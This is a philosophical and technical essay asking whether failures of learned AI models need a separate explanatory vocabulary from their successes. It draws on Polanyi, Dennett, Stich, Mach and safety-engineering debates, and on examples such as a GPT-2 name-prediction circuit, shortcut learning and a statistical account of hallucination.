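# Whether Failures of Learned AI Systems Need a Different Explanatory Vocabulary from Their Successes

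## What it means to explain a failure

A learned model is a computer system whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image classifiers and the controllers of many robots are learned models. People usually explain a learned model's successes by what it does and what it is for. They might say that it translated a sentence because it is a translator and has learned French. They disagree about how to explain its failures. On the shared-terms view, the same concepts explain successes and failures, which differ only by the standard someone applies to them. On the separate-terms view, failures call for concepts that play no part in explaining successes. Philosophers had similar arguments about machines, minds and tools long before large neural networks existed, and machine-learning researchers now run experiments that bear on the question.

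Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on sentences such as "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". They compared the scores that the model assigned to the two names as the next word. In this example it scored Courtney higher, although Sara is the sensible recipient. Yet the model is good at this task. Across 100,000 sentences built on the same patterns, with other names, places and objects, it scored the right name higher 99,116 times and the wrong one higher 884 times. The same weights produced the right and wrong answers, and no malfunction occurred between them.

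### Where the behaviour comes from

A language model takes in text and scores every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It computes the scores through layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm compares the model's scores with the word that actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that word's score. After a very large number of these adjustments, the developers stop and keep the weights as they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, calls this stage pre-training. For newer systems, developers add post-training, in which they train the model further on chosen examples or reward the outputs they want. GPT-2 small had only pre-training.

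Nobody writes a rule about names when training GPT-2 small. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The result can surprise the developers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59, with one path through the network approximating the sum while another determines the last digit. No one at the company designed either path. This makes failures awkward to explain. When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, the programmer looks for the line of code that does something other than what she meant. GPT-2 small has no such line, only a great many numbers, and the same numbers produce the right name on the other 99 per cent of sentences.

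To get further, researchers look for structure in the network's activity as it runs. Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something a person can name. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space, or roughly, particular mixtures of the activity of many units. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four different objects called features, from single neurons to the nodes of a circuit, and traces the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In an example from Anthropic, Claude was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is, and it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When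 the researchers swapped those features for the ones that stand for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

A circuit is a small subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for sentences like the one about Sara. It uses 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. An attention head is a part that carries information from one word's position to another's. Much simplified, some heads detect that Courtney occurs twice, others send a signal against the repeated name, and because of that signal a last group copies Sara to the output. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means replacing the activity of the other heads with a neutral value, such as an average, and checking whether the circuit still gives the answer. A circuit is therefore a hypothesis, and it is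 often incomplete. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one real causal path and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

### Standards, faults and malfunctions

The output "Courtney" is wrong only relative to a standard, not because of anything in the model's arithmetic. A standard is whatever makes an output count as right or wrong, such as a label, a specification, a designer's intention or a user's need. Here the standard is a labelling rule, chosen by the researchers, that counts the name occurring once as correct, and they compared only the two names. A reader unfamiliar with the test might well think "the dog" a better recipient for a bone than either woman. A failure is an output or action that falls short of a stated standard, so changing the standard can remove or create a failure while every number in the model stays the same. De Ridder (2006), in *Mechanistic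 artefact explanation*, makes the same point about manufactured things in general. It makes sense to speak of a device's proper function, but physically none of its behaviours is more proper than another.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a version of the vocabulary engineers use to explain failures, in which a fault leads to an error and an error to a failure. A fault may lie dormant for years until some input activates it. It then produces an error, which is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. The error can spread from component to component, but many errors never affect the service the system delivers, because something overwrites them or a spare component covers for the bad one. The system fails when an error makes its service depart from what it should be. The failure of a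 component is also a fault in the larger system that contains it. If a program for addressing letters relied on GPT-2 small to name the recipient, the answer "Courtney" would be a fault in that program.

Two of the three links are easy to find in the Sara case. The failure is the preference for Courtney, and the error is whatever internal activity led to it. (Machine-learning researchers use "error" for the wrong answer itself, which causes some confusion between the fields.) The fault is harder to identify, though the wording of the sentence could count as the input that activates a dormant one. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so someone has to judge which cause counts. The candidates here include certain weights, the training text, the size of the network and the choice to train it on predicting words at all. Humbatova and colleagues,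 as reported in *TopoMap* (2025), define a fault in a learned component more narrowly, as an inadequacy for the task caused by a human mistake in development or training. It is hard to say what mistake anybody made about Sara and Courtney. Either this is a failure without a fault, or "fault" just means "weights that give the wrong answer on this sentence", in which case the word adds nothing to the report of the failure.

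*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that these terms lack consistent meanings across standards. It adopts an international standard in which errors include human actions and a fault is the manifestation of an error, which reverses the first two links. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what a system is intended to do, so a system can meet its written specification and still fail if the specification described the function badly. They accept that this makes some failures disputable. GPT-2 small has no specification about names, and entire positions depend on whether learned models have functions or specifications in the engineer's sense.

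Strictly speaking, a thermostat with a corroded contact malfunctions, because it no longer does what it is for. A sound thermostat mounted above a radiator turns the heating off too early, but it does not malfunction, because it is working as built. Common usage of "malfunction" ignores this difference. Avižienis and colleagues mention the word only in passing, as a label for some kinds of failure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information and flawed code under "Malfunctions", whether or not anything failed to work as built. The answer "Courtney" is a malfunction by that usage, but whether it is one in the strict sense depends on what GPT-2 small is for.

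### Why this and not that

The question "Why did the model fail on the Sara sentence?" is incomplete without an alternative to compare the failure with. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and he called the alternative the foil. A cause that explains an event against one foil may not explain it against another. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while a lack of food reserves explains why the famine struck India rather than other countries. On Lipton's account, a good answer cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If Smith and Jones both had syphilis but only Smith developed paresis, one of its late complications, then syphilis caused Smith's paresis but cannot explain why he rather than Jones developed it.

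The explanation of a failure depends on which success it is compared with. The weights cannot explain why GPT-2 small got this sentence wrong when it gets nearly all the others right, because they were the same each time. The difference must lie in the words and in what the network does with them. But if the comparison is with a larger model that gets the same sentence right, the words are the same for both models, and the explanation lies in the weights, which depend on the training data and the size of the network.

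A further question is why the model preferred Courtney to Sara in this single run. This is harder for Lipton, who conceded that his account works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare. He wrote that an enquirer would really like to compare a case with itself as it would have been without the effect. A researcher can very nearly do this with a learned model, though not with a patient, because the weights stay fixed and the same sentence can be run again with a single internal value changed. Zhang and colleagues did something like this inside a cut-down version of the model. They replaced information from the original object word with information from the word "snack", which restored the right name in 107 of 137 failures.

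The right explanation also depends on what the enquirer wants to do with it. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) distinguish reproducing a failure, which requires knowing conditions sufficient to bring it about, from avoiding it, which requires knowing what changes would prevent it. They argue that earlier work on causal explanations of system failures does not supply the second kind of knowledge. In the Sara case, the same sentence and the same weights are trivially sufficient to produce "Courtney" again, but knowing that is of little help to anyone who wants "Sara".

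This matters to the dispute about vocabulary because people tend to pick different foils for success and failure. A researcher asked why the model prefers Sara in an ordinary sentence is likely to compare it with a system that merely guesses, and will describe a mechanism. When asked why it prefers Courtney in this sentence, the same researcher compares the model with its own usual success and looks for what is unusual. The two answers will use different words even if there is no matching division inside the model.

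### Four senses of "a different vocabulary"

Some of the words at issue, such as "mistake", "false" and "hallucination", only mark an output as wrong. "Hallucination" usually means a fluent output that is false or refers to something that does not exist. All sides accept that failures need such words. This concedes little, because neither "right" nor "wrong" appears in the system's arithmetic. They disagree about three stronger claims.

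If the object word helped lead the model to answer Courtney in the Sara sentence, it did so as an ordinary part of the input. Every sentence in the test has an object word, including those the model gets right, so the failure would not have a different kind of cause from the successes. A cosmic ray that flipped a bit in the computer's memory halfway through the sentence would be a different kind of cause, and it would be reasonable to explain the answer by it even though it plays no part in the successes.

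The claim might instead concern the level of description. De Ridder distinguishes two ways of explaining how a device works. One starts with the overall behaviour and works down to the roles of the parts. Edison's patent for the phonograph, for example, allows the mouthpiece any form so long as it reinforces hissing consonants. The other starts with the materials and their arrangement and works up, as when the springiness of steel explains how a paperclip holds paper. Someone might think that the successes of GPT-2 small can be explained in terms of roles ("these heads copy the name that occurs once") but that its failures can be explained only in terms of the numbers. The level of description is separate from the kind of cause, because the same cause can be described at both levels. De Ridder uses a single pattern of explanation for devices that work and devices that do not. When a device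 malfunctions, the account of how it works becomes an account of how it should work, which an engineer can use to find the part that departs from it.

The weakest of the disputed claims is that failures involve more parts than successes, but of the same kinds. Zhang and colleagues had to add 63 entries to the published circuit, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence, to reproduce about three quarters of the model's wrong answers. This is a problem for anyone who took the published circuit to be the full explanation of the behaviour. It does not yet support the separate-terms view, because the original entries are attention heads too.

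There are five competing views of how to explain a learned system's failures. The first, from the philosophy of machines, is that the principles a machine works by provide reasons for its successes, while its failures have only causes. The second is that a single learned process produces both right and wrong outputs, which differ only by the standard someone holds them to. The third is that a failure should be explained as a departure from what the system is for. The fourth is that many failures occur when other factors interfere with an ability the system really has. This view is supported by the distinction in linguistics between competence (an underlying ability) and performance (the behaviour in which other factors may hide or distort it). Finally, some researchers believe that the errors of AI systems are unlike both human slips and ordinary breakdowns, and need their own concepts.

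## The view that success has reasons and failure has causes

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, argued that people give reasons for what goes right and causes for what goes wrong. He meant this plain form of the separate-terms view to hold for machines, logic, law and ethics. He presented it in *Rules of Rightness*, a lecture at the University of Chicago in February 1954. The text was lost until Alessio Tartaro found a copy in the archive of Polanyi's brother Karl.

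### The patent and the burst boiler

Polanyi began by arguing that nobody can identify an object as a clock or a sewing machine without believing that it works, meaning that it serves a purpose someone has. In a patent, an inventor sets out what Polanyi called the machine's operational principle, meaning what its parts are and how they act on each other to achieve the purpose. The inventor leaves out materials and sizes wherever possible so that the patent covers the same machine built in other materials or sizes.

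A description of this kind does not cover failures. The patent defines a boiler by the principle on which it works, and a boiler that bursts has departed from that principle, so the principle cannot explain why it burst. Explaining the burst requires an engineer, who might find that the steel was under more strain than it could bear, or that corrosion had thinned it.

Polanyi argued that the inventor's patent contains knowledge that the engineer could not get from any amount of physics and chemistry. He asked his audience to imagine a machine whose purpose they did not know. They could map its physics and chemistry exactly and predict every configuration it would take up in any circumstances, but they still could not tell which of these events were the machine working properly and which were a breakdown. The map becomes useful only after someone has guessed what the machine is for. A clockmaker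 who knows that the pendulum controls the speed of a clock can learn a good deal from physics, including why some clocks fail, but physics alone would not have told him that the object was for keeping time.

Polanyi then extended the point to every system of rules. A correct court judgment has legal reasons behind it. If the judgment is mistaken, the law cannot explain it, and people look for something like personal bias. An error in reasoning is by definition a deviation from logic, but understanding why somebody made it requires psychology to find out what disturbed her thinking. These disturbing causes play the same explanatory role as the corroded metal in the boiler example.

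Polanyi also argued that a causal account of human thought that covered good and bad inferences equally would necessarily leave out the difference between them. It would treat both as effects of causes, and so provide no grounds for accepting one inference and rejecting another. He concluded that anyone who called such an account exhaustive would be denying that there are any right inferences.

That last step is too strong, because a scientist can claim to have found all the causes of an inference without claiming to have said everything about it. Similarly, a mapmaker who shows only heights can claim to have shown every height in England without denying that counties exist. The more modest point, that causes alone do not distinguish right inferences from wrong ones, still holds.

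Polanyi used the argument again in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Mullins (2023), in *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"*, locates it in chapter 11, where a section with the lecture's title leads into one called "Causes and Reasons". According to Mullins, the distinction is clearer in the book than in the lecture because Polanyi states in the book that a person can give reasons for an action only within a system of rules about what is right. Mullins also describes the causes of failure as working at a lower level than the rules. Psychology cannot show that an inference is valid, but it may explain why someone who tried to reason logically failed.

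Polanyi's contrast between reasons and causes is uneven because he was comparing two different kinds of explanation. The patent explains how boilers of a certain design work and why each part is there, while the engineer explains why one boiler burst on one day. An explanation of why another boiler did not burst that day would cite the pressure and the thickness of the steel, just as the explanation of the failure does. Reasons can justify a design or show that a theorem follows from its axioms. Polanyi was right that it would be meaningless to enquire into the causes of a theorem, but a mathematician's coming to believe the theorem is an event, and it has causes like any other. Sociologists of knowledge later insisted on looking for the same kinds of causes behind true beliefs as behind false ones.

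An example in the lecture raises another difficulty. In 1663 the Marquis of Worcester described a wheel that he thought falling weights would keep turning forever. It could not work because its operational principle contradicts the conservation of energy. Even a perfectly made wheel would stop, so strained metal or rust cannot explain the failure. Polanyi treated this as a criticism of the principle, much like a criticism of a law, and did not count it among the failures that need a causal explanation. But anyone who had paid for the wheel would call it a failure, and explaining it requires finding the wrong step in the principle, using the same terms in which the inventor explained how the wheel was supposed to work.

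### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett allowed for both sorts of failure. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three strategies, which he called stances, that an opponent might use to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. An opponent taking the physical stance applies the laws of nature to the machine's actual physical state. Dennett thought this would be a "herculean labor" for a chess computer, though possible in principle. An opponent taking the design stance starts with the program, or with a diagram of what each part is for, and assumes that every part does its job. This is how a typist knows that the bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin. An opponent taking the intentional stance treats the computer as having information and goals, which are close enough to beliefs and desires, and works out the most rational move. The best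 chess programs had already become too complicated for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent did best to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human player.

A prediction from the design stance goes wrong if the machine breaks down. Dennett wrote that people can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance, as when they see that a computer will not answer because it is unplugged or full of flood water. He allowed one exception, for products that manufacturers design to fail after a certain time. A prediction from the intentional stance depends on the quality of the design as well as on the machine working, so it can go wrong even when every part is sound, because of what Dennett called "design weaknesses and lapses".

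So a chess computer can fail by breakdown or by poor design. Suppose one machine makes an absurd move because a transistor has burnt out. A repairman will explain the move by the state of the transistor, which nobody would mention in explaining the machine's good moves. Another machine loses because its program values bishops too highly, though every transistor works as it should. A programmer would explain the loss by the rule for valuing pieces, and she would use the same rule to explain the program's wins. Polanyi's account fits the burnt-out transistor well but not the overvalued bishops, because the programmer explains that loss in the same vocabulary as the wins.

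Programming mistakes count as poor design, at least on Dennett's definitions. He counted the program as part of the computer's design, and said that one could predict a response by following the program's instructions. Someone can therefore predict the effects of a bug by following the instructions as written, but not by knowing only what the programmer meant to write.

Dennett's remark about malfunction was only about prediction, and he thought that tracing the energy through the circuits would predict a computer's good moves as well. Nor did he think that beliefs and desires were the final explanation of a success. Saying that the computer moved its queen because it wanted to protect the piece takes the machine's intelligence for granted. Dennett compared this to taking out a loan, which the theorist must eventually repay by describing a design that produces the intelligent behaviour. That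 design would then explain both the good moves and the bad ones.

The intentional stance sets failures aside. Dennett offered to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He left a margin for those who misheard, were being difficult or made a slip of the tongue. He could make this bet without knowing how mathematicians' brains work, but without that knowledge he couldn't predict who would answer wrongly or what their wrong answers would be.

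If there are too many exceptions to set aside, the observer has to stop assuming that the system is rational. Dennett imagined a creature that follows an elementary rule of logic on some subjects but not on others. An observer can replace the general rule with narrower ones for the subjects on which the creature reasons well. But each imperfection makes the predictions more cumbersome, and eventually the observer gives up the assumption and predicts from the design stance instead.

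### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, objected that people do not do this when they meet an ordinary mistake. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich first assumes that the boy is not yet very good at doing sums in his head, rather than that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Stich can say this while still regarding the boy as someone with beliefs and desires.

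Stich's larger argument was that Dennett had tied the notion of belief to ideal rationality. An ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. Dennett had granted that no actual system is ideally rational, but Stich thought that Dennett had left himself no coherent way to describe imperfect ones. For example, an astronaut might set the controls wrongly and send the craft into a spin because the on-board computer was down and he made a mistake working out the setting by hand, or because he could see an asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither would make sense for an ideally rational astronaut. Psychologists who study how people reason badly would face the same problem, because they describe almost all of their findings in terms of what people believe.

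Dennett could avoid this problem by saying that natural selection makes creatures nearly rational, so real believers differ little from ideal ones. Stich replied that selection favours useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. An animal that falls ill after one meal may come to believe that every similar food is poisonous. Most of these beliefs might be false, but the animal will do very well if it has plenty of other food.

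Stich accepted that some mistakes cannot be explained in the vocabulary of belief. He imagined a factory worker called Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto says that he had memorised the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody would believe him, and an investigator would look for a hidden motive. Stich explained this by saying that people who ascribe beliefs to others compare them with themselves rather than with an ideal reasoner. Everyone gets sums wrong sometimes, so the boy's mistake is easy to understand, whereas few people can imagine making Otto's. If this is right, the vocabulary of belief can explain familiar mistakes as well as successes, but not unfamiliar mistakes.

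Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), which followed Stich's paper in the same volume of *Philosophical Topics*. Stich had described a hard line, which plays down the difference between real believers and the ideal, and a soft line, which adjusts the ideal to allow for limited memory and reasoning. Dennett took up both, arguing that people are close enough to rational for the intentional stance to work, and that rationality need not mean perfect consistency, since settling for a good enough answer can be rational.

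Earlier remarks by Dennett, which Stich quotes, suggest how he might have handled the case of the boy. A chess player may predict that her opponent will forget about a knight once she moves her queen. Dennett agreed that people make such predictions in terms of what the opponent will remember or forget. But he regarded them as loose generalisations about human frailty, and thought that making them rigorous would require restating them from the design or physical stance. "Not yet very good at sums" looks like a generalisation of this sort. Dennett was also wary of building a permitted amount of error into the theory of belief, which he compared to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves.

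They disagreed about less than it seems, as the steps in the astronaut's mistake show. Dennett's intentional stance had always allowed for misinformation, so it can accommodate a false belief. Once the astronaut had the wrong figure, it was reasonable to turn the control to that figure, and his reasons explain this exactly as they would have explained a correct setting. They cannot explain the slip in the arithmetic. Explaining the slip requires something like skill, memory or tiredness, and this much of Polanyi's view still stands. But skill and memory also help explain the sums that the astronaut gets right. Similarly, the boy gives the wrong change because he is not yet good at sums, and if his older sister gives the right change, her skill at sums may well explain it.

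### A machine without a patent

When GPT-2 small preferred Courtney to Sara, no hardware had broken, so Dennett's repairman would have had nothing to fix. The failure looks more like poor design. Someone who took the intentional stance and predicted the model's answers by working out who would sensibly receive the bone would be right about 99 per cent of the time. On the remaining sentences, she would be wrong because of something about how the model works.

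Poor design implies a design, however, and it is hard to find one that covers how GPT-2 small predicts names. The program that runs the model specifies which numbers to multiply and add, and the computer followed it exactly for the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Training on next-word prediction does not guarantee a correct prediction for any particular sentence. The researchers' labelling rule only defines the right answer, while an operational principle in Polanyi's sense also describes how the parts produce it. Nobody had written such a description when OpenAI trained the model, so the wrong answers could not have departed from one.

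Researchers have since tried to write one. Wang and colleagues published a circuit in 2023 whose description is a little like a patent, since it specifies the function of each group of attention heads in producing the right name. They found the circuit by roughly the method Polanyi recommended for an unknown machine, which is to assume a purpose and then look for the parts that serve it. Dennett's design stance also allows this, because he counted the functions that people observe in a system as well as those a designer intended.

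A boiler that does not behave as its patent describes is faulty, but a principle worked out afterwards does not set such a standard. If GPT-2 small does not behave as the published circuit predicts, the circuit may just be an incomplete description, and the sensible response is to improve it. Zhang and colleagues did this when they added more attention heads to the circuit to reproduce the model's wrong answers.

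A defender of Polanyi might say that something disturbed the model, as bias disturbs a judge. The word "bone" is a plausible candidate, given the effect Zhang and colleagues got by replacing it with "snack". But people call "bone" a disturbance and "snack" harmless because they already know which answer they want. A human judge was at least trying to apply a body of law, so one can ask what kept her from applying it. To say the same of GPT-2 small, one would first have to show that it has a general method for picking the right name and that "bone" interfered with that method in this case.

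Polanyi's unknown machine is a better model for these systems than his boiler. Anyone with the weights of GPT-2 small can calculate its scores for any sentence, which comes close to the complete map he asked his audience to imagine. Neither the map nor the scores identify mistakes, and neither does a circuit that reproduces the right and wrong answers together, so research on the internals of models cannot by itself identify which outputs are failures. This is the part of Polanyi's argument that applies to learned models, but it does not favour the separate-terms view, because such research cannot by itself identify successes either.

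The computers that run learned models do sometimes break down in the strict sense, and Polanyi's account explains these cases much as he intended. When a cosmic ray flips a bit in one of the weights, the physics of the chip explains the altered number. An engineer can often check for this by loading the original weights on a sound machine and running the same input, with any random choices held fixed. If the wrong answer recurs, the model produced it; otherwise, the cause was in the hardware or in the ordinary software around the model, which, unlike the model, can depart from what a programmer intended. The result helps whoever responds to an incident decide what to repair.

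Even when a flipped bit causes a failure, physics explains only part of it. Many errors inside a computer never affect its output, as Avižienis and colleagues pointed out, so the engineer still has to explain why this one turned "Sara" into "Courtney". To do that, she would need to know what the altered weight normally contributes to the choice of a name, and she would need the same knowledge to explain the model's right answers.

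## The view that one process explains both

The Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach would have expected an engineer to need the same knowledge to explain a wrong answer as a right one. In *Knowledge and Error* (1905), he argued that knowledge and error come from the same mental sources, and that only success separates them. One of his examples is a frog that feeds by snatching at flying insects. The frog also snatches at a moving scrap of cloth and gets caught on the hook behind it. The same habit, working normally, explains both the frog's meals and its capture, and only the moving object differs.

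Mach measured success by usefulness. He called knowledge a biologically useful mental experience, in a passage that Lenin quoted while attacking Mach's philosophy. Whether a frog's snatching reflex is useful depends on the frog's surroundings as well as on the frog, so an anatomist could describe the reflex completely without learning whether it will kill the animal.

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor proposed a similar rule of method, which he called symmetry. It holds that the same types of cause should explain both true and false beliefs. He was objecting to writers who explained accepted science by the evidence for it and cited upbringing, politics or vanity only when a scientist got something wrong.

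The case of N-rays, a form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903, illustrates the rule. Blondlot and his colleagues detected the rays by small changes in the brightness of a faint light, and dozens of scientists reported seeing them. Then an American visitor secretly removed a prism from the apparatus, and the observers still reported seeing the rays. Expectations can help explain this mistake, but they also contribute to correct observations. A few years later, Ernest Rutherford's assistants sat in the dark counting faint flashes on a screen, and their training and expectations helped them see flashes that were really there.

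Bloor could accept the objection that the flashes helped to cause the true belief, whereas there were no N-rays to cause the false one. He asked for the same types of cause, and in both laboratories a trained observer with a theory in mind was looking at a faint light. He did not deny that one belief was true and the other false; his rule was about how to explain beliefs and left open how to judge them.

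### Skipped pages and daydreaming drivers

Safety researchers took up the idea for practical reasons. In *The ETTO Principle*, Erik Hollnagel rejected the assumption that failures and successes have different origins. ETTO stands for "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off", which people make all the time at work. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) applies the idea to hospitals. The guideline for a common complaint such as headache or asthma may run to fifty pages, and emergency staff who followed all of it for every patient would have almost no time left for treatment. So they adjust, and might skip a check that rarely finds anything. Such adjustments are why most patients get good care, and occasionally why a patient comes to harm. An investigator who discovers that a doctor skipped a step has therefore not found what distinguishes the bad case if the doctor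 also skips that step in cases that go well.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on accident investigations for decades, thinks this view is badly confused. In *Safety III* (2020), she complains that Hollnagel never defines "things" or "go right", while engineers define failure by a specification. She considers braking in time to avoid a collision and failing to do so plainly different ways for things to happen. She also sees little point in investigating success, because engineers who designed a car's brakes already know why they usually stop the car, and after a crash they need to know why the brakes didn't.

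Leveson's own example supports Hollnagel more than she allows. Her reasons why drivers usually avoid hitting the car ahead include cases in which the driver was not paying attention, but nobody was in front or his attention came back just in time by luck. So the daydreaming that explains the crash also occurred on some safe journeys. Leveson replies that an investigator can learn from such conditions only that they did not hold on the day of the crash. But someone who asks why the driver crashed on this journey rather than on the others wants to know that there was a car in front this time.

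Leveson also writes that systems "always work as designed", even when the result is not what anybody wanted or specified. Anyone who believes this already explains a machine's successes and failures by the same design, and uses the specification to tell them apart. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how investigators should spend their time and how far to trust people to improvise. Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), a blog post that agrees in part with each side, describes the disagreement about improvisation. Hollnagel's school holds that every design is incomplete and that people must adapt to fill the gaps, whereas Leveson thinks relying on people to adapt is itself dangerous.

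Neither of them was writing about learned models, and the argument changes when applied to such models. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that purely technological components can be described as either working or failed, because engineers design each one to provide a specific function. Leveson can take success for granted for much the same reason, since engineers have the plans and rarely use parts whose behaviour they don't understand. A neural network is technology, but nobody designed each of its parts to provide a specific function. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about a mathematical theory of how networks learn, but they say no unified framework so far explains why or how networks perform so well. An engineer investigating a learned model's mistake therefore can't skip its successes by assuming she already understands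 them. Leveson would draw a harsher conclusion, because she thinks it unethical to let people's lives depend on a system whose hazards its designers cannot explain.

Leveson's (2026) warning in *Safety-III* against learning from success alone applies to learned models without adjustment. She calls this folly because a run of good results shows only that a procedure is safe under the conditions people have met so far.

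### Wolves in the snow

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of wolves and dogs by answering "wolf" if there is snow in the picture and "dog" otherwise. A tester shows it 50 photographs of each animal. Forty-five of the wolves and five of the dogs are standing in snow. The classifier labels 90 photographs correctly and mislabels the five wolves on bare ground and the five dogs in snow. The same rule explains all 100 answers. If the tester had been testing for snow instead, all 100 would have been correct.

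A tester who did not know the rule would probably say that the classifier got 90 photographs right because it can recognise wolves. She would then need a different explanation for the other 10, and might say that the snow had confused it. She would be using a separate vocabulary for failure because she had misunderstood the successes. The best reason to take the one-process view seriously as practical advice is that an odd failure may be the first sign that people have misunderstood why a system usually works. The example also supports Leveson's warning, since another thousand photographs with the same mix of backgrounds would only make the tester more confident, while a few photographs of wolves in summer would reveal the rule.

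In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice, though people often retell the story as if the flaw had been an accident. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. When they showed 27 graduate students 10 of its predictions, 8 of them correct, 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture had most influenced the prediction, only three did. The experiment is good evidence about how people judge classifiers, but it cannot show how often classifiers learn to rely on cues like snow when nobody arranges it.

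In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues collected unplanned cases of networks learning shortcuts, which are rules that do well on data like the training data but fail under harder conditions. One network that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token that staff placed in the image. Because some of the hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, this worked well until the network was given X-rays from a new hospital. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that many failures of neural networks were symptoms of a single tendency to learn shortcuts. They noted that animals have this tendency too, citing rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart but were actually smelling the paint.

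Those networks were small by present standards, but larger language models take shortcuts too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib et al., 2025) found that language models had learned to associate grammatical patterns with subject matter. A model that answers "France" when asked where Paris is may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with a similar grammatical pattern. If it does, the pattern may also have contributed to the correct answer.

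### Why language models make things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination is an ordinary statistical error. Hallucination looks like a harder case for the one-process view because inventing a fact seems quite different from reporting one. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, none of them even in the right season.

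Their main result links writing false statements to misjudging them. It starts by dividing all plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Someone then makes up a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. The language model can take this test as a judge. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability greater than 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. If *V* is the number of valid statements and *m* is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong, then the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

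$$2m - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the share of the training text and the share of the model's own output that the judge would accept. Ordinary training on next-word prediction tends to make this gap small, because while a gap remains, the model could improve its training score just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

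The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both lead to errors in the model's writing. If it accepts a false statement, the model must have given that statement a fairly high probability, and so will sometimes write it. If it rejects some of the true statements in the training text, then statements it would reject make up about the same share of a well-calibrated model's output. Nearly all of these are false, because there are far more false statements than true ones.

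A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about half a per cent. If the judge gets 10 per cent of the test wrong and the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 19 per cent of the model's answers are errors.

No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can learn only those that appear in its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many will be missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of examples seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next example will be new. Suppose that the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and that 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If later questions come from the same mixture, about 20 per cent of them will be about people whose birthdays are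 missing from the text. After allowances for chance and lucky guesses, the theorem implies that a perfectly calibrated model will get at least 18 per cent of its answers wrong. The allowance for chance is much larger in small samples, so this minimum falls to about 8 per cent with a million statements, and with ten thousand the theorem sets no minimum above zero.

Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because their number indicates how many other facts never appear there. A model need not get the facts that appear once wrong, since it could memorise all of them.

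Other errors arise because a model is the wrong kind for its task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. It has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, because its prediction depends only on "out of". If it writes "her mind" both times, the two-word limit explains both the right ending in the first sentence and the wrong one in the second.

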